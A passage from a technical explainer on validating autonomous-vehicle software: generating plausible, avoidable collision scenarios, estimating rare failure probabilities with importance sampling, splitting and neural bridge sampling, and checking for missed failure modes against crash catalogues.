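$$\mathbf{a} = \boldsymbol{\epsilon} + u_\theta(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}, C)$$

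Thirty correction steps then pull chosen vehicles towards their neighbours and keep them on the road. Generating a scene takes 48.6 seconds, about half as long as with the fastest of three diffusion methods. The generator replans from the new state as the vehicles move, so they can respond to one another.

The tests covered 100 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. The collision rate was 39% to 46%, depending on how many vehicles the generator controlled. A scene counted as a collision if any two road users touched. The study does not name a separate planner as the system under test.

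Without any correction steps, RiskFlow's network produced collisions in 44 to 51 of the 100 scenes, more than the full method in every setting. Adding the pull towards danger to a version that already had the road rule caused collisions in only one or two more scenes. A model that reproduces recorded traffic should almost never crash, so many of these collisions are probably the network's own mistakes.

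The road rule did reduce off-road driving. With five controlled vehicles, the share of positions off the road fell from 2.03% without corrections to 0.89% with both kinds. The same study also shows that generating collisions can make scenarios less realistic. As the number of vehicles STRIVE controlled rose from two to ten, its collision score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.68 to 1.00, while its realism score fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Part of the realism score measures distance from the recorded positions, so even a believable emergency stop lowers it if the recorded driver didn't brake.

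| Generator | Ordinary driving learned from | Ego vehicle | Collision rate | Realism measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffScene | Trained agents in CARLA | Three planners that react | 79–87% | Similarity to agents' paths and accelerations |
| SaFeR | Waymo recordings | Replays its recorded path | 76% | Similarity to recorded speeds and accelerations |
| RiskFlow | nuScenes recordings | No separate planner named | 39–46%, any two road users | Time off the road, distance from the recording, similarity of accelerations |

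Ranking the three by collision rate would be a mistake.

### Two seconds before the crash

A simpler test of avoidability needs no learned values. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models to create collisions on a CARLA highway map. One writes batches of scenarios, and the other gives it new directions when the search stops improving. Each scenario steers two vehicles to positions relative to the ego vehicle, such as "ahead" or "front-left", so they move with it. CARLA's built-in autopilot drives the ego vehicle and can react.

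For each collision, Ghazal and colleagues check the two seconds before impact. The collision is avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the ego vehicle has at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or if the clear distance ahead is greater than

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5$$

The speed $v$ is in metres per second, $a$ is an assumed braking deceleration of 6.5 m/s², and 1.5 metres is a safety margin.

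Suppose a car cuts in and stops 45 metres ahead, with no room to steer around it. At 60 miles per hour (26.8 metres a second), the ego vehicle needs 55.3 + 1.5 = 56.8 metres to stop, so it can't avoid a collision. At 48 miles per hour it needs 36.9 metres and can stop in time. However, the formula leaves out reaction time. A half-second delay at 48 miles per hour adds 10.7 metres, bringing the total to 47.6 metres, more than the 45 available.

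The test can also be wrong about which way the danger comes from. If another vehicle hits the car from behind on an empty road, there is plenty of clear distance ahead, so the formula labels the crash avoidable, although braking would make it worse. (The software can exclude some rear impacts, depending on its settings.)

Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the window, the deceleration and the distances themselves, without an external standard. They warn that the test is only a proxy and doesn't replace an analysis of everything the car could have done. They call it weak evidence that a scenario exposes a flaw engineers could correct.

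The avoidable label depended strongly on speed in these results. The share of collisions labelled avoidable was 80.3% at a target speed of 48 miles per hour and 39.8% at 60, although the autopilot collided in about the same share of scenarios (90.5% and 91.1%). The method ran a new search at each speed, so the scenarios also differed. With PAFOT, an older genetic search, the share of collisions labelled avoidable was 31% at both speeds.

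### Should a tester discard unavoidable crashes?

There is a good case for discarding unavoidable crashes. Fixing the software can't prevent a crash like the one in which a pedestrian walks into a stationary car, and engineers who had to review a thousand such reports would have less time for avoidable crashes. Unavoidable crashes also make systems harder to compare, because they add the same failures to the records of good and bad systems.

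But a crash that is unavoidable two seconds before impact may have been easy to prevent five seconds before. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead. By the formula above, a car at 30 miles per hour needs 15.3 metres to stop, so it hits the child and the crash counts as unavoidable. At 20 miles per hour, the car needs 7.6 metres and stops in time. A careful driver slows down beside a parked van near a school because a child might be behind it. The mistake was driving too fast before the two-second window began. SaFeR's feasibility value has the same weakness, since it takes the car's current speed as given.

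In *Teach-to-Crash*, the faster and slower settings produced nearly equal numbers of collisions per run, but about 165 were avoidable at the faster setting and 326 at the slower one. A tester who discarded the unavoidable collisions would count half as many failures against the faster car, partly because it was going too fast to stop.

Discarding a crash as unavoidable is safer if a careful reference driver, placed in the same scenario from the beginning, would have crashed too. The reference driver chooses its own speed, so a crash isn't discarded just because the tested car was going too fast to avoid it. This check requires a second simulation for each collision and an agreed model of careful driving, and its accuracy depends on that model.

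### SafeBench and the price of caution

Developers who use dangerous tests to guide their work need to know whether a car that does well in them also drives well in ordinary conditions. Xu, Ding and colleagues, in *SafeBench* (2022), built a common platform in CARLA to compare driving agents. It covers eight kinds of pre-crash situation, with ten routes for each and four methods of generating scenarios. The table shows the overall scores of four agents trained by reinforcement learning. The score combines ten measures, including collisions, progress and smoothness, and higher is better.

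| Agent | Ordinary scenarios | Dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 |

SAC performed best in ordinary scenarios but worst in dangerous ones. PPO performed best in dangerous scenarios and was slightly behind SAC and TD3 in ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues see a trade-off between performance in ordinary and dangerous scenarios, but four agents are too few to establish this, and DDPG did poorly in both.

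The way they chose the scenarios also affects the result. They tried 3,140 scenarios on four agents of the same types, with the same basic inputs, and kept the 2,352 that made at least two of them crash, so lower scores on the selected scenarios were almost guaranteed. Some of the generators had also searched for collisions against a substitute SAC agent, which may be why SAC came last. PPO's lead seems more reliable, since it also had the lowest collision rates on CausalAF's scenarios. But it ran red lights and stop signs more often than the other three agents, so whether it was the safest depends on which failures the tester counts.

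Later results on the same platform cast doubt on whether this trade-off is necessary. In the *DiffScene* study, Xu and colleagues retrained a SAC agent on dangerous scenarios at the crossing and tested it on a mix of scenarios from all seven generators. Its collision rate fell from 90% to 26% when it was retrained on DiffScene's scenarios, and to 32% when it was retrained on those from *Learning to Collide*. Most of the retrained agents still had no collisions in ordinary scenarios. Like the 2020 cyclist experiments, these results suggest that an agent can learn to handle danger without crashing more in ordinary driving, although collision counts don't measure whether its driving became slow or jerky.

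### From the simulator to the track

All of these collisions took place in simulation, and a simulated failure may be due to the simulator. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that needs no test drive. The tester describes the failure scenario as a short program, searches a collection of labelled real sensor data for moments that match it, and runs the system on those recordings. If the failure disappears, the synthetic images may have caused it. The check suits perception errors, such as a missed pedestrian, but is less useful for planning, because a recording can't show what would have happened if the car had braked.

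*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the more direct experiment, in which researchers took scenarios from simulation to a test track with a real car running Baidu's Apollo software. In eight track runs of the two scenarios that had failed in simulation, the car broke the safety requirement five times and once hit the test pedestrian, after braking and then repeatedly inching forward while the pedestrian hesitated. Scenarios that were clearly safe in simulation produced no violations, and a marginally safe scenario produced one.

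Simulated failures can recur in reality, and simulation helped to choose the right tests. But the rate is very uncertain. The eight runs came from only two scenarios, and even if they were independent, five out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 91%.

Individual track runs also differed a lot from the simulation and from each other. In one scenario that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance to the pedestrian was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres in the first track run. In another, it ranged from 3 to 14 metres between runs of the same test. One safe track run is therefore weak evidence that a simulated failure would not happen in reality.

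Failures that happen only in the real world are harder to catch than those that happen only in simulation, because a search in simulation can't find them. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small-scale physical car with its simulated counterpart and found that some failures of the neural network appeared only in the real world. The physical car also tended to follow its path less accurately, probably because of changing light, friction and mechanical delays. Repeating only the simulated failures on a track would miss the failures that simulation doesn't reproduce. The study recommends also testing the physical car on scenarios that the simulated car passed, starting with those in which the network was least certain.

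## How is the probability of failure estimated from generated scenarios?

After finding plausible, avoidable collisions, a tester can estimate how often they would happen in traffic by correcting for how much more often the generator produces each one than traffic does. The correction is necessary because a generator that reproduces only collisions gives a collision rate of 100%, whether the car crashes often or almost never in traffic.

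### Weighting each collision

The probability of failure is an average over the base distribution $p$. Multiplying and dividing by the density $q$ of the generator, which statisticians call the proposal, turns it into an average over generated scenarios:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbb{1}[\text{fail}]\, p(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x} = \int \mathbb{1}[\text{fail}]\, \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\, q(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\sim q}\big[\mathbb{1}[\text{fail}]\, w(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

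To estimate the probability of failure by importance sampling, the tester draws $N$ scenarios from the generator and simulates them. The estimate is the sum of the weights $w(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$ of the scenarios that fail, divided by $N$.

In the invented example of the two cyclists, 6 of every 100,000 crossings end in a collision with the fast cyclist and 2 in a collision with the slow one. If each kind of collision counts as a single scenario, and a generator produces only these collisions, half of each kind, then the fast cyclist's weight is 0.00006/0.5 = 0.00012 and the slow cyclist's is 0.00002/0.5 = 0.00004. The average weight is 0.00008, which is the correct collision rate even though every generated scenario fails.

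If the generator produced the two kinds in their true proportions, 75% and 25%, both weights would be 0.00008, and a single draw would give the exact answer. The failure distribution is therefore the ideal proposal. Nobody can use it directly, because its density contains the unknown $P_{\text{fail}}$, but the methods below are all attempts to approximate it.

The tester needs the density $q(\mathbf{x})$ of every sampled scenario. A normalizing flow gives this density exactly, but a diffusion model produces samples without it, and computing it takes considerable extra work. A model that samples failures well is therefore not necessarily good for estimating how often they occur.

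### Half the risk, with a small error bar

Importance sampling is correct on average if the proposal gives some density to every failure that can occur. That condition is weaker than it sounds. In the two-corner problem, the true probability of failure is 3.6 in a million, half of it in each corner. Take a standard bell curve centred on the right-hand corner, $(3, 3)$, as the proposal. The weight of a draw is then

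$$w(\mathbf{x}) = e^{\,9 - 3(x_0 + x_1)}$$

A quarter of the draws fail in the right-hand corner, with weights of at most 0.00012. After 10,000 draws, the estimate will be close to 1.8 in a million, which is half of the true value, even though its standard error is only about 4%.

The proposal reaches the left-hand corner with a probability of about 5 in 10 billion per draw, and a draw that lands there has a weight in the thousands. About one experiment in 200,000 would contain such a draw, and its estimate of the probability of failure would typically be near 37%, which is far too high. All the other experiments give about half of the true value, so the method is correct on average only because of these rare overestimates.

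*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for one variable with failures on both sides. With any realistic number of draws, the estimate settles on the probability of failure on the side where the tester centred the proposal, and the measured error does not reveal that the other side is missing. The estimate can miss much more than half of the true probability. For example, if a standard normal variable causes a failure at 4 or above and at -3 or below, a proposal centred on 4 gives an estimate of 3 failures in 100,000, while the true figure is 138.

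In another test, on a two-dimensional problem with two modes, the cross-entropy method with one bell curve gave an estimate about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error stayed below 5% in most settings. With two bell curves, the estimate was accurate. Missing a mode always leaves failures out of the sum, which makes the system look safer than it is.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

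Multilevel splitting avoids having to design a proposal. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones, using a series of falling thresholds $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K = r_{\text{fail}}$ for the safety margin $\rho$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \Pr[\rho \le L_1] \times \Pr[\rho \le L_2 \mid \rho \le L_1] \times \dots \times \Pr[\rho \le L_K \mid \rho \le L_{K-1}]$$

In the two-corner problem, a tenth of ordinary scenarios have a margin of 2.24 or less, and a tenth of those have a margin of 1.53 or less. The next thresholds are 0.99, 0.55 and 0.16, each met by a tenth of the scenarios that met the one before. Of the scenarios with a margin of 0.16 or less, 36.4% fail, so the estimated probability of failure is $0.1^5 \times 0.364 = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}$.

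To estimate each factor, the tester might simulate 1,000 scenarios, keep the 100 most dangerous, copy each one ten times and make small random changes to the copies. The tester undoes any change that raises the margin above the threshold, and accepts only some of the changes that make a scenario less probable. These rules keep the dangerous scenarios in the same proportions relative to each other as in the base distribution.

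With ten changes per scenario at each level, the two-corner problem takes about 51,000 simulations. If the scenarios at each level were independent, the typical error would be 22%, compared with 230% for the same number of ordinary random draws.

Copies of the same scenario aren't independent, though, and small changes seldom move a scenario from one corner to the other. A failure mode that is rare at an early level can be lost at that level. If it makes up 0.2% of the dangerous scenarios, it will be missing from a group of 100 about 82% of the time. In the two-dimensional test by Arief and colleagues, splitting underestimated the probability of failure by 30% to 40%.

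### Neural bridge sampling

Neural bridge sampling, the 2020 method of Sinha and colleagues, replaces the hard thresholds with a gradual tilt. Let $m(\mathbf{x})$ be the distance to failure, which is $\rho - r_{\text{fail}}$ for a safe scenario and zero for a failure. Each rung $k$ of a ladder has the density

$$\tilde{p}_k(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})\, e^{-\beta_k m(\mathbf{x})}$$

up to a constant. On the lowest rung, $\beta_0 = 0$ gives the base distribution. At $\beta = 2$, a scenario 1 unit from failure keeps 14% of its density and one 3 units away keeps 0.25%, while failures keep all of theirs. As $\beta$ grows, the distribution approaches the failure distribution. The method climbs as follows:

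1. Draw $N$ scenarios from the base distribution and simulate them.
2. Raise $\beta$ as far as possible while the tilt still leaves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total probability. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the two-corner problem needs five or six rungs.
3. Copy scenarios in proportion to their new tilt factor, so the dangerous ones become more common.
4. Move each copy with several steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, guided by the slope of the tilted density.
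5. Train a normalizing flow that turns the moved scenarios into a standard bell curve.
6. Estimate how much total probability the new tilt removed, and return to step 2 until a large enough share of the scenarios fail.

The slope in step 4 has two parts for a safe scenario:

$$\nabla \log \tilde{p}_k(\mathbf{x}) = \nabla \log p(\mathbf{x}) - \beta_k \nabla \rho(\mathbf{x})$$

The first part moves scenarios towards ordinary conditions, and the second moves them towards failure. Pushing every scenario straight towards failure, as a gradient-based attack does, would invalidate the estimate. In the two-corner problem, it would move all scenarios onto the two lines where $|x_0| = x_1$, and the tester could no longer work out how probable they had been.

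Let $Z_k$ be the total area under $\tilde{p}_k$, with $Z_0 = 1$. The estimate is a product of ratios, multiplied by the share of scenarios on the last rung that fail:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0} \times \frac{Z_2}{Z_1} \times \dots \times \frac{Z_K}{Z_{K-1}} \times \Pr_K[\text{fail}]$$

Multilevel splitting is the special case in which each tilt factor is 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The smoother tilt allows the tester to use scenarios from both neighbouring rungs for each ratio:

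$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\big[\sqrt{\tilde{p}_k/\tilde{p}_{k-1}}\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}_k\big[\sqrt{\tilde{p}_{k-1}/\tilde{p}_k}\,\big]}$$

A small example shows that this works. Suppose 90% of scenarios on the lower rung are safe, with a tilt factor of 0.1, and the other 10% are failures, with a factor of 1. The remaining area is 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19. The numerator is $0.9\sqrt{0.1} + 0.1 = 0.385$. On the upper rung, 47% of scenarios are safe and 53% are failures, so the denominator is $0.474\sqrt{10} + 0.526 = 2.02$. The ratio is 0.19, which matches the remaining area.

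The ratio is accurate when neighbouring rungs overlap. A common measure of overlap is $G = \int \sqrt{P_{k-1}(\mathbf{x})\, P_k(\mathbf{x})}\, d\mathbf{x}$, where $P_k$ is $\tilde{p}_k$ divided by its area. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap, and the squared error of the estimate grows roughly with $1/G^2$. Two standard bell curves three units apart have an overlap of only 0.32. The method therefore trains a flow for each rung that maps it onto nearly the same bell curve. The mapped rungs overlap almost completely, and the flows' determinants keep the areas correct. The mapping requires two extra simulations per scenario and rung, usually far fewer than the moves in step 4 require.

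Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem, and repeated each test ten times. The table shows the typical relative error, which is the square root of the mean-square error they report. For the two racing agents, this error includes only the variation between trials.

| Problem | True failure rate | Random simulation | Splitting | Bridge sampling without flows | Neural bridge sampling |
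|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| First rocket | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Second rocket | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| First racing agent | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Second racing agent | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling had the lowest error in every test. The flows helped most in MountainCar, where the failures occupy a thin, curved region. There, both splitting and bridge sampling without flows did worse than random simulation. In the two-corner problem, random simulation was the better choice for failures more common than about 1 in 1,000, because the ladder takes more computation than it saves.

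The racing result is weaker than the paper suggests. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the method clearly shows the second agent to be safer. But with errors of 48% and 35%, one run per agent would give about 25 ± 12 failures per million for the first agent and 9.5 ± 3.3 for the second, so it takes several runs to tell the two rates apart reliably.

The main practical difficulty is computing the slope of the safety margin, which step 4 needs. This is hard in the racing simulator because it draws images, so the researchers estimated the slope from a Gaussian process fitted to simulation results. Most realistic driving simulators present the same problem, and an approximate slope can lead the scenarios away from a failure region that the fitted model doesn't contain. The paper's error bounds also assume many scenarios and enough moves to explore each rung thoroughly, which is hard to achieve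 when a wide safe region separates the failure modes.

### Accelerated tests of driving software

Two years earlier, much of the same group had applied importance sampling to a complete driving system in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018). They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of highway in California with the ego vehicle and five others driven by neural networks trained on recorded traffic. The cross-entropy method varied the five vehicles' starting positions, speeds and headings, along with 404 numbers in the network that controlled their behaviour. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

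The learned proposal, which boxed in the ego vehicle and made the vehicles behind it about 20% faster, produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as random simulation. The paper reports this ratio as the speed-up. For the rarest events in one table, 100,000 runs gave an estimate of 19.8 ± 8.9 per million with the proposal and 20 ± 14 without it. Random simulation would need about 2.5 times as many runs to match the smaller error. For the most common events in the table, the proposal didn't reduce the error.

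The speed-up also excludes the simulations used to learn the proposal, which in this experiment took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations. If the tester had used all 600,000 runs for random simulation, the error for the rarest events would have been about half as large. Learning a proposal reduces the total number of simulations needed only if the tester can reuse it, for example on later versions of the software, or if failures are much rarer.

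Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported far larger gains in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature*. Most moments of a drive involve no danger, so a learning algorithm learns very little from them. The researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together. The surrounding vehicles then learned when to make a hostile manoeuvre, and importance weights corrected the estimate for these manoeuvres. In tests with a real automated car on a track, surrounded by simulated traffic, they reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2018 one, because the possible gain grows as failures get rarer.

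Choosing disturbances moment by moment has a simple ideal form. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that a run now in state $s$ will end in failure. The best proposal multiplies the ordinary probability of each disturbance by $V(s')/V(s)$, where $s'$ is the state it leads to. If the current risk is 0.4% and one disturbance raises it to 40%, that disturbance becomes 100 times as likely. Over a run that ends in failure, where $V = 1$, the weights cancel:

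$$w = \frac{V(s_0)}{V(s_1)} \times \frac{V(s_1)}{V(s_2)} \times \dots \times \frac{V(s_{T-1})}{1} = V(s_0)$$

Every failed run then has the same weight, which is the probability of failure. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) learns $V$ and the proposal together. In a small grid world with a failure rate of about 0.4%, its method needed 552 runs, compared with 19,306 for random simulation. This is a 35-fold reduction in runs, but each run was longer, so the number of simulated time steps fell by a factor of 9.

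In December 2024, Delecki and colleagues used neural networks to choose a bell curve of disturbances for each state. This suits the balancing pendulum because the disturbances can push it further in whichever direction it already leans, so a single bell curve per state covers falls to both sides. To train the networks, the method keeps a set of runs and repeatedly generates a possible replacement for each one. It accepts the replacement with probability $\min(1, \tilde{w}'/\tilde{w})$, where $\tilde{w}'$ and $\tilde{w}$ are the weights of the new and old runs, calculated with a smoothed version of the failure threshold. The networks then learn from the runs that remain.

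| System | Failure rate | Cross-entropy method, average error | State-dependent proposal, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | -54% ± 5 | -4% ± 6 |
| Car and pedestrian at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | -22% ± 11 | -2% ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | -18% ± 50 | -5% ± 27 |
| F-16 autopilot | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

The reference rates came from 10 million random runs and are uncertain by 4% to 7%, so the new method's remaining average errors could be due to errors in the references. In the aircraft test, the cross-entropy method mostly generated scenarios where the other aircraft approached from below, while the new proposal covered approaches from above and below.

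A bell curve for each state still can't represent two very different disturbances that are both dangerous in the same state. Long runs are also difficult, because the weight is the product of the ratios at every time step. If the ratio is 0.95 per step in one run and 0.94 in another, the runs' weights differ by a factor of about 8 after 200 steps.

### What "certifiable" guarantees

Arief and colleagues offer a guarantee against missed modes, although it covers only an upper bound. With enough draws, their estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

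$$\Pr\big[\hat{P} < (1-\varepsilon)\, P_{\text{fail}}\big] \le \delta$$

for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a risk $\delta$ that the tester chooses. The estimate may be far too high, but it is unlikely to be much too low. The number of draws it needs grows only with a power of $\log(1/P_{\text{fail}})$, whereas random simulation needs a number that grows with $1/P_{\text{fail}}$.

The guarantee depends on a strong assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. If a scenario fails, every scenario that is at least as extreme in all variables must fail too. One safe simulation therefore proves that every scenario no more extreme in any variable is also safe. For example, a safe run at $(2, 2.5)$ shows that the whole rectangle between that point and the origin is safe. The method treats every scenario not proven safe in this way as a possible failure. A neural network learns a simpler boundary that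 still encloses all the possible failures. The method then finds the most probable point in each part of the enclosed region and centers a bell curve on each one to estimate the region's total probability.

In the two-corner problem, safe runs might clear everything except the scenarios where both $|x_0|$ and $x_1$ exceed 2.9. The upper bound would then be 7.0 in a million, almost twice the true value, even though the cleared region stops only 0.1 short of the real boundary.

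Monotonicity is plausible when a car follows another that brakes, since harder braking is usually more dangerous. Arief and colleagues tested such a case with 15 random actions by the leading car. Random simulation found no crash in 10,000 runs. Their method could estimate an upper bound on the crash rate with a precision of about 1%, using 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for random simulation. The bound itself can be well above the crash rate. Their evidence for monotonicity is a set of plots that vary two actions at a time, and they describe the case only as close to monotone.

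The assumption fails for the cyclist at the crossing because riding faster can make her safer. At 5 metres a second she may collide with the car, while at 8 she may be across before it arrives. A safe run at one speed therefore doesn't mean that she would be safe at lower speeds, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor that gives up the guarantee to get closer to the true rate. It uses the neural network only to place the bell curves, and it counts actual failures in simulation. In a test where one car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle while another follows closely behind, the estimate was within about 1% of the reference and needed 2.4 times fewer runs than random simulation. For a classifier of noisy traffic signs, it needed 43 times fewer. The methods designed to give an upper bound produced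 estimates 2.5 to 14 times too high in these tests. The paper's headline figure of more than 600 times fewer runs comes from a comparison with a calculated number of random runs, which were not carried out. In the sign test, the search for bell-curve centres stopped after the first 100, which took 72 hours, although the network's failure region has many more.

"Certifiable" is a statistical term here and doesn't imply regulatory approval, though such estimates can contribute to approval. For example, work by Moss and colleagues supplements evidence for the US aviation regulator about an autonomous cargo aircraft. They estimate failure rates for a neural network that detects runways, where each test gives only a pass or a fail. They fit a Gaussian process to those results as a function of the aircraft's approach angle and distance, then apply importance sampling to the fitted model, which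 takes little compute to evaluate. The estimate also omits any failure region that the fitted model lacks.

### A small change in the base distribution

All these methods take the base distribution as given, and the two-corner problem shows how accurate it has to be. In the table, the failure regions stay fixed and only the variance of the two variables changes.

| Variance of each variable | Probability of failure | Compared with a variance of 1 |
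|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.34 times |
| 1.0 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 1.1 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 times |
| 1.2 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 times |
| 1.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28 times |

A 10% increase in variance, about 5% in standard deviation, multiplies the probability of failure by 2.5. That is a larger error than missing one of the two corners would cause. A variance estimated from 200 recordings has a standard error of about 10%, and reducing this to 1% takes 20,000 recordings.

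Even with exactly the right variance, the estimate can be wrong, because failures depend on the tails of the distribution, where recordings are scarce. Student's t distributions with ten degrees of freedom, scaled to a variance of 1, look much like bell curves near the centre but have somewhat heavier tails. Using them in place of the bell curves raises the probability of failure to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than seven times the original value.

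With importance sampling, a tester can check this sensitivity without running new simulations. The tester keeps the proposal $q$ and the simulated outcomes, replaces $p$ in the weights with another plausible base distribution, and recomputes the estimate. This works as long as the proposal produces enough of the scenarios that the new distribution makes common. The tester can then report a range of failure rates over all the base distributions that fit the recordings. For rare failures, this range may span a factor of ten even when the sampling error is only a few percent.

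## How can a tester tell that a kind of failure has been missed?

Coverage, the share of true failures that have a generated one nearby, reveals a missing mode only if the tester already has a set of true failures. Wang and colleagues and Delecki and colleagues collected theirs by random simulation, but a tester who can do that has much less need for a generator. Even a good set can lack a mode. If a mode holds a share $s$ of all failures, the chance that it is absent from $n$ independent failures is

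$$(1-s)^n$$

A failure mode that accounts for 0.1% of failures is absent from a set of 1,000 failures with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 3,000 failures. To have the same chance of seeing all of ten such modes, the tester needs about 5,300.

In the 2025 intersection study, cars from the south caused 1.45 collisions per million simulated runs, so finding 3,000 of these collisions would take about two billion runs. At 47 seconds per run, the speed of the commercial truck simulator, that would take about 3,000 years on one machine.

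Such a rare mode can still matter, even though it hardly changes the estimated failure rate, because its share of that rate depends on the base distribution, which changes with conditions. For example, dark traffic lights are much more common during a power cut.

### Counting types of collision

A tester who doesn't know the full set of true failures can at least count the kinds found so far. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, counted them for Baidu's Apollo software on a simulated straight road with two other vehicles. They ran each search method three times, with 1,600 steps per run.

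| Method | Collisions, average | Types, average | Types, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 6 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 10 |

Chen and colleagues' claim that their method doubles the diversity of earlier methods holds only for AV-Fuzzer. Their method finds two more types of failure than MOSAT.

AV-Fuzzer keeps the scenarios in which the vehicles come closest and makes small changes to them, so it tends to repeat one kind of near-collision. The new method's first stage looks for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. Conflicts are much easier to find than collisions because most are harmless. This stage speeds up or slows down the other vehicles so that they reach a place at about the same time as the ego vehicle, and it favours scenarios with many conflicts. The second stage takes the scenario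 with the most conflicts and narrows the time gaps, for example by making a vehicle ahead brake.

One scenario can contain conflicts in several places, and each can lead to a different type of collision. Three of the 12 collision types came from a single scenario in which a vehicle changes lanes and then drives straight. The method found 7 types without the first stage, and 4 when random changes also replaced the targeted ones.

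Chen and colleagues sorted the collisions by hand according to how the vehicles moved, which they acknowledge is subjective. The three runs found 9, 12 and 11 of the 12 types in the catalogue, so the first run missed at least three.

Comparing runs can give a rough estimate of the total. If two independent runs find $n_1$ and $n_2$ types, and $m$ of these are the same, the total is about

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

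Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching, marking and catching again. The runs with 9 and 11 types must share at least 8, so the estimated total is at most 12.4 and the catalogue of 12 looks complete. But this method can only estimate how many types the repeated search is able to reach. When Chen and colleagues let the search use the whole map, with three other vehicles, they found four more types.

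### Checking against a catalogue of crashes

A tester can check for missed failures against a list of known crash types compiled independently of the search. NHTSA, the US regulator, lists 37 types of situation that precede crashes, with the share of crashes for each. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to generate as many of these types as their data allowed. A language model turned a description of each type into a formal specification, and a solver then altered ordinary traffic scenes to satisfy it.

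If $f_k$ is the share of crashes that belong to type $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 when the method has produced at least one valid scenario of that type and 0 otherwise, the weighted coverage is

$$C = \sum_k f_k\, c_k$$

| Types | Number | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37 | 100% |
| Involve another road user and suit the method | 23 | 71.3% |
| Possible with the available maps and recordings | 16 | 57.8% |
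| At least one valid scenario | 11 | 46.9% |

The 11 types are only 30% of the list, but they include some of the most common. Running into a stopped vehicle accounts for 16.4% of crashes, so it counts about 23 times as much as the one pedestrian type, at 0.7%. The weights are based on how often crashes happen, not how severe they are. A tester who cares most about deaths would need weights that count pedestrian crashes much more heavily.

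A type counts in full after a single valid scenario, and four of the 11 types had just one in 16 or 24 attempts. "Valid" means only that the dangerous situation occurs as described and the car has a way to avoid a collision, not that any driving software failed. The 46.9% therefore measures what the generator can produce, and a tester still has to run the software on many variations of each type.

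Another weakness of the catalogue is that it describes crashes of human drivers, and the most common of these may be rare for a machine. Machines also fail in ways that people don't. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo's planning software and traced its failures to 15 root causes. Eleven of these made the car stop permanently or fail its task without hitting anything, so a list of crashes would not include them.

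One of the 11 is a deadlock at a stop sign. Apollo makes the car stop by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and removes the wall only while the software classifies the situation as a stop sign. In this failure, the car could not change lanes as planned, so the software calculated a new route and cleared its planning history. By then the front of the car had crossed the stop line, and the software classified the situation as ordinary driving, so the wall stayed and the car never moved again.

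### Where one kind ends and the next begins

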